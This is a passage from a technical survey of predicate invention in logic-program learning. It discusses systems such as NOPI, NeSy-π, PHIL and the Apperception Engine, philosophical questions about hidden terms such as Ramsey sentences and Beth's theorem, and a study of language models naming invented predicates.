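Cerna and Cropper's system, NOPI, adds negation to Popper's method. They tested it partly on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about arrangements of coloured pieces. For the rule "all the pieces are red", NOPI learned a program of the same form as the one for safe nodes:

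```
z(A) :- scene(A), not inv1(A).
inv1(A) :- piece(A,B), not red(B).
```

`inv1` means "contains a piece that is not red". Popper, which cannot negate an invented predicate, returned four rules without any new terms. One of them accepts an arrangement if it contains an upright piece whose size equals one of its coordinates. Every word in that rule comes from the given vocabulary, but a reader could not tell from it that the secret rule is about red pieces. NOPI's program, which uses `inv1`, is easier to follow and scored 100% on new cases, while Popper's scored 55%.

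Negation becomes harder to read when it is nested. For "the largest piece is red", NOPI invented two predicates (the variables here have new names: S is an arrangement, P and Q are pieces, and M and N are sizes):

```
zendo(S) :- scene(S), piece(S,P), not inv1(P,S).
inv1(P,S) :- piece(S,Q), size(Q,N), not inv2(N,P).
inv2(N,P) :- size(P,M), red(P), N =< M.
```

`inv2` holds if P is red and at least as large as N. `inv1` holds if the arrangement contains some piece Q for which `inv2` fails, because P is not red or is smaller than Q. The target requires a piece for which `inv1` is false, so that piece must be red and at least as large as all the others. The reader wants the opposite concept to `inv1`. A literal name for `inv1`, such as "not red or not the largest", would put a double negative in the first rule.

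NOPI scored 100% on 22 of 23 tasks and 92% on the other. Popper scored zero on 16 of them and never scored above 82%. Cerna and Cropper had picked these tasks because negation and invention should help with them. On tasks that needed neither, NOPI did worse than Popper because it had many more programs to search. Cerna and Cropper say the main limitation is that NOPI cannot detect which kind of task it has been given.

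### Extracting repeated parts

Refactoring starts from rules that a system has already learned. It looks for groups of conditions that occur again and again, gives each group a new predicate, and rewrites the rules. In this made-up example, four rules decide which parents qualify for different benefits:

```
bus_pass(X)   :- parent(X,Y), attends(Y,S), employed(X), rural(S).
meal_grant(X) :- parent(X,Y), attends(Y,S), employed(X), public(S).
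after_care(X) :- parent(X,Y), attends(Y,S), employed(X), primary(S).
fee_relief(X) :- parent(X,Y), attends(Y,S), employed(X), private(S).
```

The first two conditions belong together, so someone tidying these rules by hand might write `inv1(X,S) :- parent(X,Y), attends(Y,S)`, which means "X has a child at school S". If a group of c conditions occurs in m rules, replacing it with a new term removes m(c−1) atoms, and the definition adds c+1. Here, the replacement removes four atoms and the definition adds three, so the program shrinks from 20 atoms to 19.

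A method that minimises the number of atoms can shorten the program further by putting `employed(X)` into the definition as well. This removes eight atoms and adds four, leaving a program of 16. `inv1` now means "X has a job and a child at school S". The definition includes the extra condition only because all four rules happen to contain it. If a fifth benefit later becomes available to unemployed parents, its rule cannot use the term.

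Knorf, a refactoring system that Cropper and Dumančić describe, lists possible new rules and has a solver choose the set that compresses the program most. It removed half or more of the atoms from the programs in its tests. *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation* (2024) describes MaxRefactor, which also treats refactoring as an optimisation problem and achieved a compression rate up to 60% better than the best earlier method. The user only has to supply a program. Researchers have also found higher accuracy and shorter learning times when an ILP system uses refactored background knowledge for new tasks.

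*Theory reconstruction* proposes something similar for patterns in data. It builds terms from facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom. One such term is `h1`, which is true of people who smoke and have cancer. A good set of terms must let the system recover the original patterns and score well on a further measure, and the paper suggests compression or sparsity. A reader can understand `h1` immediately, but it comes with three similar terms, two of which differ only in which of two friends smokes.

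### Definitions that take other predicates as arguments

A program becomes shorter still if a predicate can be an argument of another predicate, which is what makes a program higher-order. Cropper and Dumančić compare two programs that remove the last letter from each word in a list, turning "alice, bob, carol" into "alic, bo, caro". Metagol's ordinary version has three rules and 14 atoms, because it has to go through the list one word at a time. An extension of Metagol returned this version, shown here with more telling variable names:

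```
f(List,Result) :- map(List,Result,f1).
f1(Word,Short) :- reverse(Word,X), tail(X,Y), reverse(Y,Short).
```

`f1` reverses a word, removes its first letter and reverses it back. `map(List,Result,f1)` applies `f1` to every word in List and collects the shortened words in Result. This version has only six atoms, but the user had to supply `map`. Most programmers know `map`, so for them it is a public predicate in the sense of Muggleton and colleagues, but it is private for everybody else. Defining it adds about ten atoms, which makes the program longer than the ordinary one.

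*Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) calls this reliance on supplied definitions a clear limitation. It sketches how a learner might invent the equivalent of `map` while learning to decrypt text, and reports that preliminary work suggests this is possible. The sketched program names the predicate `decrypt1`, so even a programmer familiar with `map` would first have to recognise it under that name.

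### Predicates for what is in a picture

Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, apply predicate invention to images of coloured objects on a table. A neural network finds the objects, and a learner describes the scene with six given predicates, including shape, colour, distance and direction. The learner starts with a very general rule and adds conditions, and the system, NeSy-π, combines promising rules into new predicates. Suppose three of these rules are "two objects are blue", "two objects are red" and "two objects are green". A new predicate holds if at least one of the rules in a chosen group does, so three rules allow four predicates, one for each pair of rules and one for all three. In general, n rules allow 2ⁿ − n − 1 predicates, which for 20 rules is more than a million. The user therefore has to limit how many rules a predicate may combine, and the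 system keeps only the predicates with the best scores.

The score is the product of two averages, where r(d) is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the predicate holds in picture d:

```
P = average of r(d) over the positive pictures
N = average of 1 − r(d) over the negative pictures
score = P × N
```

Adding an alternative can never lower P or raise N. If no training picture contains a pair of green objects, "blue or red pair" and "pair of the same colour" get the same score, so the examples give no reason to prefer the second, more natural concept.

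Some of the results are easy to interpret. For pictures of three identical objects, NeSy-π invented one predicate that lists the shapes all three may share and another that lists the colours. Its definition of "close" is odder. The system divides the width of the table into 20 equal bands, and `inv_pred253` consists of five rules, one for each band from 20% to 45% of the width. Two objects nearer than that do not count as close. The definition also conflicts with the description of the training pictures, in which close objects are at most a seventh of the table's width apart. A reader who named the predicate "close" after looking at a few pictures would miss this, but it is plain from the definition.

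Sha and colleagues found that invention raised the score on "close" from 0.43 to 0.91. On pictures of letters made from objects, it raised the average score only from 0.855 to 0.911, but it cut training time from about 126 minutes per letter to 65. When they used letters with one object removed as negative cases, the average N dropped from 0.98 to 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the learner without invention, so the rules often accepted a letter with a piece missing. They call the new concepts explainable and interpretable, but their four research questions are about usefulness, complex patterns, efficiency and robustness.

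### Layers of probabilistic rules

The predicate `r_1_1`, which Gentili and colleagues suggest calling "collaborated on", comes from a system called PHIL, whose programs have several layers and attach a probability to each rule. The part of the program that concerns `r_1_1` amounts to this, with illustrative probabilities:

```
advised_by(A,B) : 0.3 :- r_1_1(A,B,C), professor(B), student(A),
                         project(C,B), project(C,A).
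r_1_1(A,B,C) : 0.2 :- publication(D,B,C), publication(D,A,C).
```

The top rule concerns a student and a professor who work on the same project, C. The rule below it defines `r_1_1` to mean that A and B have a joint publication, D, from that project. Gentili and colleagues call such defined predicates "hidden".

The probabilities make the definition harder to understand than it looks. With one joint publication, `r_1_1` holds with probability 0.2. Each further publication provides another independent chance, so with two the probability is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Multiplying by 0.3 gives the probability that the professor advises the student, which is 0.06 with one publication and 0.108 with two. `r_1_1` therefore behaves more like a degree of evidence that two people worked closely together than like the plain fact that "collaborated on" suggests.

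Unfolding can change what such a program predicts. Replacing `r_1_1` with its definition gives a single rule with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. The prediction stays the same for one publication, but for two it rises from 0.108 to 1 − 0.94², or about 0.116, so a reader cannot simply remove the extra layer. PHIL adjusts the program's probabilities to fit the examples, so two programs with the same rules can give `r_1_1` quite different weight.

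### Are shorter programs easier to read?

Invented terms are attractive partly because people often assume that they make learned rules easier to read. Cropper and Dumančić compare predicate invention to the way programmers write helper functions to avoid repetition or improve readability. An automatic method can aim to avoid repetition without making the rules more readable.

Cropper and Morel's robot task makes the comparison easy because the robot only has to move right 16 times. The given vocabulary contains a single predicate, `right`, for moving one step.

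| Program | Atoms | Invented terms | How a reader finds the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, no invention | 17 | 0 | count 16 conditions |
| POPPI's program | 10 | 1 | multiply 4 by 4 |
| Metagol's program | 12 | 3 | double 1 four times |

POPPI's program is the shortest and may well be the easiest to check. Metagol's program is also shorter than the single rule, but its reader has to keep track of three terms, `f1` to `f3`, that stand for eight, four and two steps. Measuring difficulty by counting atoms gives a repeated word and an unfamiliar one the same weight.

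It also doesn't account for what the reader wants to know. Cropper and Dumančić show two programs that find a duplicate in a list. Metagol's program has seven atoms and no invented predicate. In it, an element is a duplicate if it is the first in the list and occurs again later, or if it is a duplicate in the rest of the list. Metaopt, a version of Metagol that looks for fast programs, returned a program with ten atoms and an invented predicate, `f1`. This program sorts the list and then looks for two equal adjacent elements. The shorter program is closer to what "duplicate" means, but the longer one is better for a reader who wants to know how to find duplicates quickly in a long list.

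Sometimes the terms that shorten a program are the ones people use. The official rules of Connect Four define a winning line using rows, columns and diagonals. Cropper and Dumančić point out that these auxiliary predicates are not strictly necessary but make the rules much smaller. They also report that the invention methods of the time could not yet do well on a collection of such games. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the older methods as slow and prone to producing intermediate predicates without a clear meaning.

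A preference for short programs cannot by itself prevent this, and the other objectives do not measure readability either. POPPI minimizes the number of atoms, refactoring maximizes compression, NeSy-π scores how well positive pictures are separated from negative ones, and Metaopt counts the steps of a computation. Only experiments with readers can show how long people take to learn a term and what mistakes they make with it.

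The logic does not require this measure. Cropper and Morel define invention as useful if it leads to a solution with a lower cost. Their definition allows any cost function, though they use the number of atoms. A different function could assign a higher cost to terms that readers do not know. FastLAS, another system in Cropper and Dumančić's survey, already lets users supply their own scoring function, but it cannot invent predicates.

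## Hidden terms without a definition, and what fixes their meaning

Suppose a learner records which pairs of small objects repel each other and explains the records with a hidden predicate, `h`. Two different objects repel each other exactly when both have `h` or both lack it:

```
repel(X,Y) :- h(X), h(Y).
repel(X,Y) :- not h(X), not h(Y).
```

No rule defines `h`, so a reader can only work out which objects could have it. There are seven objects, a to g, and someone has tested four pairs:

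| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| a and b | repel |
| b and c | do not repel |
| d and e | do not repel |
| f and g | repel |

Object b has `h` exactly when a does, and c has it exactly when a does not, so one choice settles all three. The pair d and e needs a separate choice, and so does the pair f and g, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign `h`. In general, suppose a line joins every two objects that someone has tested together, and these lines link the objects into k separate groups. If at least one assignment fits the results, then 2ᵏ assignments fit. An untested object counts as a group of its own.

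The eight assignments give different predictions for untested pairs. Only four of them, for example, predict that a and d repel each other. Testing that pair merges two groups and leaves four assignments, and a test that links f to the rest leaves two. So six well-chosen tests are enough to predict the other 15 of the 21 pairs. But `h` holds in one of the last two assignments wherever it fails in the other. Both give the same prediction for every pair, so no further test of repulsion can separate them. Electric charge works the same way, since like charges repel and physicists call one kind positive only by convention.

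The theory can still be false. If a repels b and b repels c, but a and c don't repel each other, no assignment of `h` works. Among any three objects, either none or two of the pairs must fail to repel.

### What is left when the term goes

In the 1929 paper "Theories", the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to state a theory without its theoretical terms. His method replaces each term with a variable and puts "there is some property such that" in front. For the theory about `h`, the Ramsey sentence is "There is some property P such that any two different objects repel each other exactly when both have P or both lack it." This sentence has the same consequences about repulsion as the original theory, and a reader only has to understand "repel". The mirror-image problem also disappears, because P can be either version of `h`.

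The Ramsey sentence may assert very little, however. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that science reveals only the structure of the unperceived world, and later philosophers applied it to Ramsey sentences. If any set of objects counts as a property, however arbitrary, then P can be the set containing any one object and everything it repels. This set satisfies the theory as long as the condition on three objects holds. The Ramsey sentence therefore asserts no more than that condition, which mentions only repulsion.

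If a theory also posits objects that nobody has observed, its Ramsey sentence requires the world to contain enough things to fill their roles. When there are enough, the sentence is true whenever the observed facts fit into some model of the theory, meaning a situation in which all its statements hold.

One reply is to restrict what counts as a property. David Lewis distinguished natural properties, such as mass and charge, from arbitrary collections. If P has to be natural, the Ramsey sentence could be false even though the pattern of repulsion is right. But applying this restriction requires knowing which properties are natural, and records of repulsion don't contain that information.

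Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter, but replied that we know more about the unperceived world than its structure, for instance that it is continuous in space and time with what we perceive. For a learned rule, the equivalent is a link between the hidden predicate and a relation whose meaning the reader already knows. Other philosophers require P to have a causal role, so that it also correctly predicts what would happen if someone interfered with the objects. Someone who only wants predictions can reasonably accept the objection and treat `h` as a device for making them, but this gives no grounds for calling `h` "charge".

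### When the theory does fix the term

The logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that if a first-order theory fixes a hidden term `h`, then `h` can be defined in the given vocabulary. A first-order theory generalises about objects but not about properties. It fixes `h` if any two of its models that have the same objects and agree on the given vocabulary also agree on `h`. A definition of `h` is a formula in the given vocabulary that is true of the same objects as `h` in every model of the theory.

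The converse provides a simple test, which Alessandro Padoa had described in 1900. To show that a term has no definition, find two models that differ only in that term. The mirror images do this for `h`. Now suppose someone adds one labelled case, that object a has `h`. The mirror image drops out, the theory fixes `h`, and there is a definition, as Beth's theorem requires:

```
h(X) :- X = a.
h(X) :- repel(a,X).
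```

With the label, `h` becomes a defined predicate, and a reader could even unfold it.

Beth's theorem covers both finite and infinite models, and it fails when restricted to finite ones. One counterexample is a row of objects with `before` as the given predicate and a predicate `h` that is false of the first object and then alternates. In any finite row, `h` must hold of the second object, the fourth and so on. Yet no single first-order formula using only `before` picks out the even places in every finite row. If one did, a first-order sentence could express that the last object is in an even place. That sentence would separate rows of even length from rows of odd length, which no first-order sentence can do for all finite rows. The theorem doesn't apply here because the theory doesn't fix `h` in some infinite rows. One such row consists of 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by another stretch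 that has no first member, where `h` can alternate in either of two ways.

Recursive rules lead to a similar exception. `reach`, the predicate for following arrows through a graph, has two rules, and logic programming interprets them by their least model, the smallest set of facts that satisfies them. This fixes `reach` on every graph. No first-order formula in terms of `edge` defines it, however, because "smallest" is not a first-order condition. In a graph where node `a` has only an arrow back to itself and node `b` is separate, the least model makes `reach(a,b)` false. If the two rules mean only that `reach(X,Y)` holds exactly when one of their bodies does, then `reach(a,b)` holds exactly when `reach(a,b)` holds, so it can be true or false. The lack of a first-order definition therefore doesn't show that a term's meaning is open.

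In a least model, a predicate with no rules and no facts is true of nothing. A system that learns hidden predicates must therefore also work out which objects they apply to.

### The Apperception Engine

The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues built, explains a sequence of readings with objects, starting facts, rules of change and constraints. *Making sense of sensory input* illustrates this with two sensors, some of whose readings are missing:

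| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

Three quite different theories explain these readings. The size of a theory is its number of starting facts plus the number of atoms in its rules.

| Theory | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
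| State machines | Each sensor cycles through hidden states `p1`, `p2` and `p3`, and is off only in `p3` | 16 |
| Ring | An unseen third sensor completes a ring, and each sensor passes its value to the next | 12 |
| Moving sensors | The sensors move through three unseen cells, two black and one white, and are on in the black ones | 17 |

The theories fill in the missing readings identically and agree about a and b at every later step. The cost measure selects the ring only because it is shorter to write down. In an actual run, which had to attach every sensor to a `grid` object, the engine first found a theory with two hidden states and later one with an unseen sensor. Both have a cost of 15 by the same definition.

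Newman's objection applies to the moving sensors. If we replace the cells with any three teacups, call two of them black and one white, and count each sensor as "in" whichever cup gives the correct reading at that moment, the Ramsey sentence is true. It means that the sensors repeat their pattern and that three other things exist.

The engine therefore also requires theories to be unified, which means, for example, that a chain of relations must connect all objects and every predicate must appear in some constraint. But *Making sense of sensory input* proves that every sequence whose readings respect the given constraints has a unified theory. The proof gives each object a new predicate for every time step. For a light that alternates between on and off over seven steps, it introduces `p1` to `p7`, which only count the steps. The paper calls this theory "degenerate and unilluminating". A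 system can therefore always find hidden predicates that fit the data.

In tests, the engine had four hours per task and had to predict every withheld value correctly. It solved 249 of 256 tasks about cellular automata, in which each cell in a ring of 11 switches on or off by a fixed rule. In all seven failures, it found a unified theory that made a wrong prediction. It also solved 23 of 30 letter-sequence puzzles, and three of those failures were of the same kind.

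For the automata, the researchers could check an interpretation because they had generated the data. They did not tell the engine which cells were neighbours. It introduced a relation `r`, and they interpret `r(X,Y)` as meaning that Y is immediately to the right of X. Their printed rules and readings point the other way. At the first step only cell 6 is on, and at the second cell 5 is on too. The rule that switches a cell on is:

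```
r(X,Y) ∧ on(X) ∧ off(Y) ⇒ on(Y) at the next step
```

The engine needs `r(6,5)` to switch on cell 5, so if the numbers run from left to right, `r(X,Y)` means that Y is to the left of X. The engine recovered the ring of neighbours but had no information about left and right, and the people who supplied those words apparently reversed the two.

### Learning about magnets

Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, model how a child might learn a theory of magnetism. Their program uses two nested searches to tackle the "chicken-and-egg" problem that Bonawitz and colleagues describe. The outer search proposes a random change to the laws, which can introduce blank predicates such as `f` and `g`. The inner search goes through the objects one by one to decide which should have `f` and which `g`. The program always accepts a change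 that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less and less often. The score rewards a close fit, short laws and predicates that apply to few objects.

The simulated world contained three magnets, five other magnetic objects and two non-magnetic ones. The program received every interaction between them, and the theory it had to find amounts to this:

```
interacts(X,Y) :- f(X), f(Y).
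interacts(X,Y) :- f(X), g(Y).
interacts(X,Y) :- interacts(Y,X).
```

In 50 of 70 runs, each with 1,600 proposed changes, the program ended with this theory or a logically equivalent one. The other runs ended with part of it. In the most common sequence, the program first had a single predicate for everything that interacts and later split it into magnets and other magnetic objects, so the same placeholder can change its meaning during learning.

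The theory the program found also depended on which objects were in the box. With only one or two magnetic objects that were not magnets, it usually kept a single class and treated missing interactions as noise. Under a single class, two such objects produce just one wrong prediction, that they interact with each other, but five produce ten, and the two-class theory became more common. With only one magnet, the program mostly learned that one class interacts with the other, without a law about two magnets, because there was no second magnet to test.

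Even the correct theory doesn't fully determine which objects `g` is true of. If `g` were also true of a magnet, no prediction about two different objects would change, because the first law already covers pairs of magnets. There are three magnets, so `g` has eight possible extensions. The preference for predicates with few instances selects the one that contains no magnets. A reader who translates `g` as "magnetic" therefore has to add "but not a magnet". The paper uses "magnetic object" both with and without this restriction.

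Ullman and colleagues supplied the words "magnet" and "magnetic object" themselves, which they could do because they had built the world. The data contain only a list of interactions, which could also describe a meeting where three interpreters can talk to each other and to five delegates who share no common language, while two other people sit in soundproof booths.

In a second study, about categories such as animals and birds, the researchers gave the program more information. They supplied the rule that `is_a(X,Y)` holds if a hidden relation `s(X,Y)` does, and the program had to discover that `is_a` is transitive, which means that if a salmon is a fish and a fish is an animal, a salmon is an animal. It found the complete theory in 52 of 60 runs. The given rule narrows `s` to something close to "is a kind of", but `s` could still hold only between neighbouring levels, or also between more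 distant ones, such as salmon and animal. In a tree with one top category, two below it and two below each of those, the first version needs six pairs and the second ten, so the preference for few instances again selects the first.

### Relations computed from matrices

*Abducing Relations in Continuous Spaces* (Sato, Inoue and Sakama, 2018) describes the method that produced `r2_abd`, the relation between genres and languages. Abducing a relation means proposing it because it would explain what is already known.

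The method represents each relation as a square table with a row and a column for every object, and writes 1 where the relation holds and 0 elsewhere. Call the table for films and their genres R₁ and the table for films and their languages R₃. Multiplying R₁ by an unknown table R₂ counts, for every film and language, how many of the film's genres R₂ links to that language. Any count above 1 becomes 1, and the result should match R₃. The researchers first solve the equation without this cap, using a penalty, λ, that keeps the entries small:

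```
X = (λI + R₁ᵀR₁)⁻¹ R₁ᵀR₃
```

I is the table with ones on the diagonal, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. X contains decimals, so the method turns every entry above a cut-off into 1 and the rest into 0. It tries 50 cut-offs and keeps the one with the best F-measure. The F-measure is twice the number of pairs that the predicted and known relations share, divided by the sum of their sizes, so it equals 1 when the relations are identical.

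The answer need not be unique. Suppose the only film is *The Lord of the Rings*, an adventure and fantasy film in English. The unknown relation can link English to adventure, to fantasy or to both. Now add a French film whose only genre is adventure. To fit this film, the relation must link adventure to French, but then the rule wrongly predicts that *The Lord of the Rings* is in French. No relation fits both films, so the method has to find an approximation.

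The researchers tested the method on random relations between 10,000 objects, where they could compare its result with the true relation that had produced the data. In the sparsest case, the true relation had 1,041 pairs. The method returned 107, which reproduced the data without error. It therefore missed at least 934 true pairs, most of which could not have been inferred from the data. A pair linking Y to Z affects the data only if the known relation links something to Y, and here it did so for only about one object in ten. Sato and colleagues present the smaller relation as an advantage for large databases. But it also shows that a computed relation can fit the data perfectly and still miss nine-tenths of the true pairs, which matters to anyone who wants to know what the relation means. In a test with a hundred times as many links, the true and computed relations were almost the same size,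 with 100,190 and 99,923 pairs, and the reproduced data had three errors.

On a real database, the rule with the genre relation reached an F-measure of 0.655. Sato and colleagues compare this with a rule that treats a film's genre as its language, which scored zero. That baseline is too easy to beat because a genre is never a language. Assigning every film the most common language would be a harder test. The researchers chose the name `genre_lang` themselves.

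Another example from the same database has a better-supported name. Given where people live and their nationality, the method computed a relation between places and countries. Of the database's 1,345 relations, `located_in` was the most similar, but the match was loose because the computed relation explained nationality better. The procedure looks for a similar relation only when the computed one scores at least 0.5, and the rule with `located_in` scored 0.415.

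### Unknown causes in cello playing

Gentili and colleagues also discuss meta-level abduction, which Inoue and colleagues used in 2010 to find missing relations in a network. The method treats causal links as facts that a program can reason about. For example, one thing may cause another directly or through something in between:

```
causes(A,B) :- link(A,B).
causes(A,B) :- link(A,C), causes(C,B).
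```

If a certain arm movement makes a cello louder and the known links don't explain why, the program can propose that some X exists, with links from the movement to X and from X to the louder sound. Like a Ramsey sentence, this hypothesis asserts that something plays a role without identifying it. *Discovering Knack by Abductive Reasoning* (Furukawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2009) applied abduction to this kind of problem, including how to play a cello more loudly.

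The program cannot determine whether X is, for example, the angle of the wrist or the pressure on the bow. According to Gentili and colleagues, users have to work this out from the context, and for cello playing, researchers built databases to help performers name the new rules. A cellist who guesses that X is bow pressure can also change the pressure and listen, a kind of evidence that a table of films doesn't provide.

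### Narrowing the possibilities

More observations of the same kind reduce the eight assignments for `h` to two, but no further. A different relation can separate those two, for example if exactly the objects with `h` also stick to a glass rod. A different relation can also rule out the false family in the grandparent example, where Alice is the parent of both Ted and Harry. Suppose the learner must also explain sibling relationships, using the rule that siblings share a parent. The false family makes Ted and Harry siblings, so one negative example, `sibling(ted,harry)`, excludes it.

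Interventions can separate theories that predict the same observations. In the ring theory, sensor a passes its value to b, so if someone forces a off at a step when it would have been on, b should be off at the next step. If the sensors are independent state machines, or move through cells, b should be unaffected. The experiment does not separate the state-machine theory from the cell theory, because each cell corresponds to one hidden state, and both theories predict the same results for anything that happens to the sensors alone. Separating them would require finding a cell and repainting it.

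Labelling instances is often the easiest remedy. With three separate groups of objects, `h` needs one label in each group, but once tests have linked the groups, it needs only one in total. Relying on a single label is risky, because a wrong label reverses `h` for every object while the predictions about repulsion stay correct. A second label in the same group would usually expose the mistake. *Sticking to the Evidence?* (2012), an earlier conference paper on how preschoolers learn about magnets, points out that knowing the number of categories is not enough without knowing which objects belong to each. In a version of the task that Ullman and colleagues describe, the children could sort unlabelled blocks by whether they attracted or repelled blue and yellow ones.

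Constraints on the theory can replace labels. Suppose further tests show that c repels d and e repels f. Then c and d are on one side and the other five objects are on the other. If the theory also states that exactly two objects have `h`, these must be c and d. The Apperception Engine needs constraints. Unless the user states that a sensor is never on and off at once, a theory in which every sensor is always both on and off explains any sequence of readings. The engine's accuracy also fell noticeably when its designers removed any of the conditions for a unified theory.

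A constraint can also select the wrong reading, and the data may not reveal the error. If three objects are charged but the theory allows only two, the tests will sometimes contradict it. But if five of the seven have the property and the theory requires two, it assigns `h` to c and d, the two objects without the property, and every prediction about repulsion is still correct.

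## Naming terms after the rules are learned

Once a reader knows which objects or pairs a predicate is true of, they can choose a name for it. The choice matters because later readers will mostly rely on the name, and few of them will go back to the definition. The name can come from an expert, from a language model given the rules, or from a model given examples of what the predicate covers.

### Asking an expert

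Experts can supply the intermediate terms before learning starts, so no placeholders arise. In Alen Shapiro's structured induction, a method from the 1980s, a chess expert divided an endgame into smaller questions, named each one and supplied example positions with their answers. A program then learned a decision tree for each question, and the tree for a larger question could use the answers to smaller ones as conditions. Shapiro tried the method on king and pawn against king, and on an ending in which White has a pawn one step from promotion and Black has a rook. The resulting rules correctly classified positions that players of international master standard find difficult.

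Choosing terms before the rules are learned requires an expert who can tell which concepts will matter. Lavrac (1994) lists expert proposals as one way to extend a limited vocabulary, alongside methods in which the learner generates the terms. *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction* (Muggleton, 1987) combines the two. Duce finds conditions that several rules share and proposes a new concept for them, and a person, the "oracle", either names the concept or rejects it. CIGOL, which Muggleton and Buntine built a year later, extended this dialogue to predicates with arguments.

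Letting an expert reject a term matters as much as letting them name it. In the made-up benefit rules, the shortest program needed a predicate for "X has a job and a child at school S". An expert would probably reject that and accept "X has a child at school S" instead, which makes the program three atoms longer. Naming can also expose duplicates. When inverse resolution produces "mother or father" twice, as `inv1` and `inv2`, an expert who names both "parent" shows that they are the same predicate.

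Duce's main test was the chess ending with the pawn and the rook, which a PhD thesis had already structured by hand. Muggleton reports that the chess expert Ivan Bratko found Duce's new concepts meaningful. That is one person's opinion, and the method makes such a result more likely because the oracle can reject concepts that make no sense to it.

Gentili and colleagues consider it usually unfeasible to rename predicates by hand, because an expert has to be available to do it. They tested whether language models could choose the names instead.

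### Asking a model that sees only the rules

Gentili and colleagues replaced the names in several sets of rules with placeholders, gave the rules to seven models, and asked them to suggest one general and meaningful name for each placeholder. Each model answered three times and then picked the best of its own suggestions. Four of the models also judged the names, scoring each one 1 if it was correct and precise, 0.5 if it was correct but too general, and 0 if it was wrong. Later, 14 people scored most of the names on the same scale.

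The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the name that they had removed. These are the counts for the six sets of rules that all seven models received:

| Rules | Names needed | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Command R+ | Llama 3.2 | Falcon3 | FalconMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coauthors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| family | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
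| grandparent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cousins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| arithmetic | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| least common multiple | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 1 |

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the totals are weak evidence of what a current model can do. GPT-4o and o3-mini became unavailable before the study ended, and the researchers used GPT-5 for the last set of rules. The rules were also simple, and Gentili and colleagues point out that the models may have seen similar ones in training.

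Some failures had little to do with naming. FalconMamba responded to the arithmetic rules by copying them with different capital letters. When the researchers asked for one name at a time and put the earlier names into the rules, it got 11 of the 16 right. The same change lowered Falcon3's score from 12 to 10 and Llama's from 9 to 8. In early trials, some models also rewrote the bodies of the rules, so the researchers explicitly told them not to.

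Other mistakes are more instructive because people make them too. One arithmetic predicate was originally called `isDivisor`, a name that only Command R+ suggested. Three models suggested a version of "divisible", which reverses the arguments, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but 12 is divisible by 3. The model judges gave each of these versions an average of 0.75 and the correct name only 0.5. The human judges rated `isDivisor` highest, at 0.75, but they also gave `isDivisibleBy` an average of 0.5, so many of them must have missed the reversal.

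The researchers' count is questionable. They marked o3-mini's suggestion, `divides`, as wrong, although "3 divides 12" means the same as "3 is a divisor of 12". If that answer is correct, o3-mini named all 26 predicates correctly.

In the family rules, one placeholder stood for "parent", and FalconMamba named it "ancestor". Four of the 14 human judges gave this name full marks and another four gave it half. Half a point is defensible, since every parent is an ancestor and the scale allows 0.5 for a name that is too general. Full marks are not defensible, because replacing "parent" with "ancestor" turns the grandparent rule into "A is a grandparent of B if A is an ancestor of some C and C is an ancestor of B", which also describes a great-grandparent. None of the four model judges gave "ancestor" full marks.

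The rule for the least common multiple raises a different problem:

```
least_common_multiple(X,Y,Z) :-
    g(X,Y,V), greatest_common_divisor(X,Y,W), h(V,W,Z).
```

The original names for `g` and `h` were "product" and "quotient". For 4 and 6, the product is 24 and the greatest common divisor is 2, and dividing 24 by 2 gives 12, the least common multiple. Only GPT-4o and o3-mini worked this out. The models received no definition of either predicate, though, and the rule would be just as correct if `g` already computed the least common multiple and `h` copied V into Z. A model that answers "multiply" and "divide" is recalling the textbook formula. The same is true of "parent" in the grandparent rule, since the false family showed that the rule and its examples can fit other relations. A suggested name for a hidden predicate is therefore a guess about its meaning. The guess is probably good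 in school arithmetic, but a rule about something new has no textbook formula to recall.

The model judges scored `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate` above "multiply" and `computeLcmFromGcd` above "divide", whereas the human judges preferred the simple names. The longer names describe what the predicate does in a single rule and would be useless in another. The model judges' scores could also be erratic. For the predicate that meant "sibling" in the cousins rule, Gemini gave `siblings` full marks and `sibling` zero, while Command R+ rejected both and gave full marks to its own suggestion, `differentParents`. Pooling suggestions clearly helped in the arithmetic rules, though, where only two models had suggested `lcm` but all four judges rated it correct.

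Finally, the researchers tried rules about the structure of molecules, with 24 predicates to name, and concluded that the approach had failed. They showed the answers of GPT-4o and o3-mini but left it to a chemist to judge which were good. They note that the test was unusually hard because they had hidden nearly every name that could have given the models context.

Some of the answers are close. GPT-4o suggested `nitro_group_count` for a predicate that counts nitro groups. It did not recognise anthracene, a compound with three benzene rings in a row, and suggested `fused_aromatic_tricycles_non_overlapping`, which paraphrases the rule instead of using the chemist's term. For `ring6` it suggested `aromatic_hexagonal_bond_pattern`, which sounds expert but is wrong. The rule finds six atoms in a ring, whatever the types of the bonds between them, and reports those types. It therefore accepts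 non-aromatic rings as well as aromatic ones such as benzene.

### Showing how a term is used

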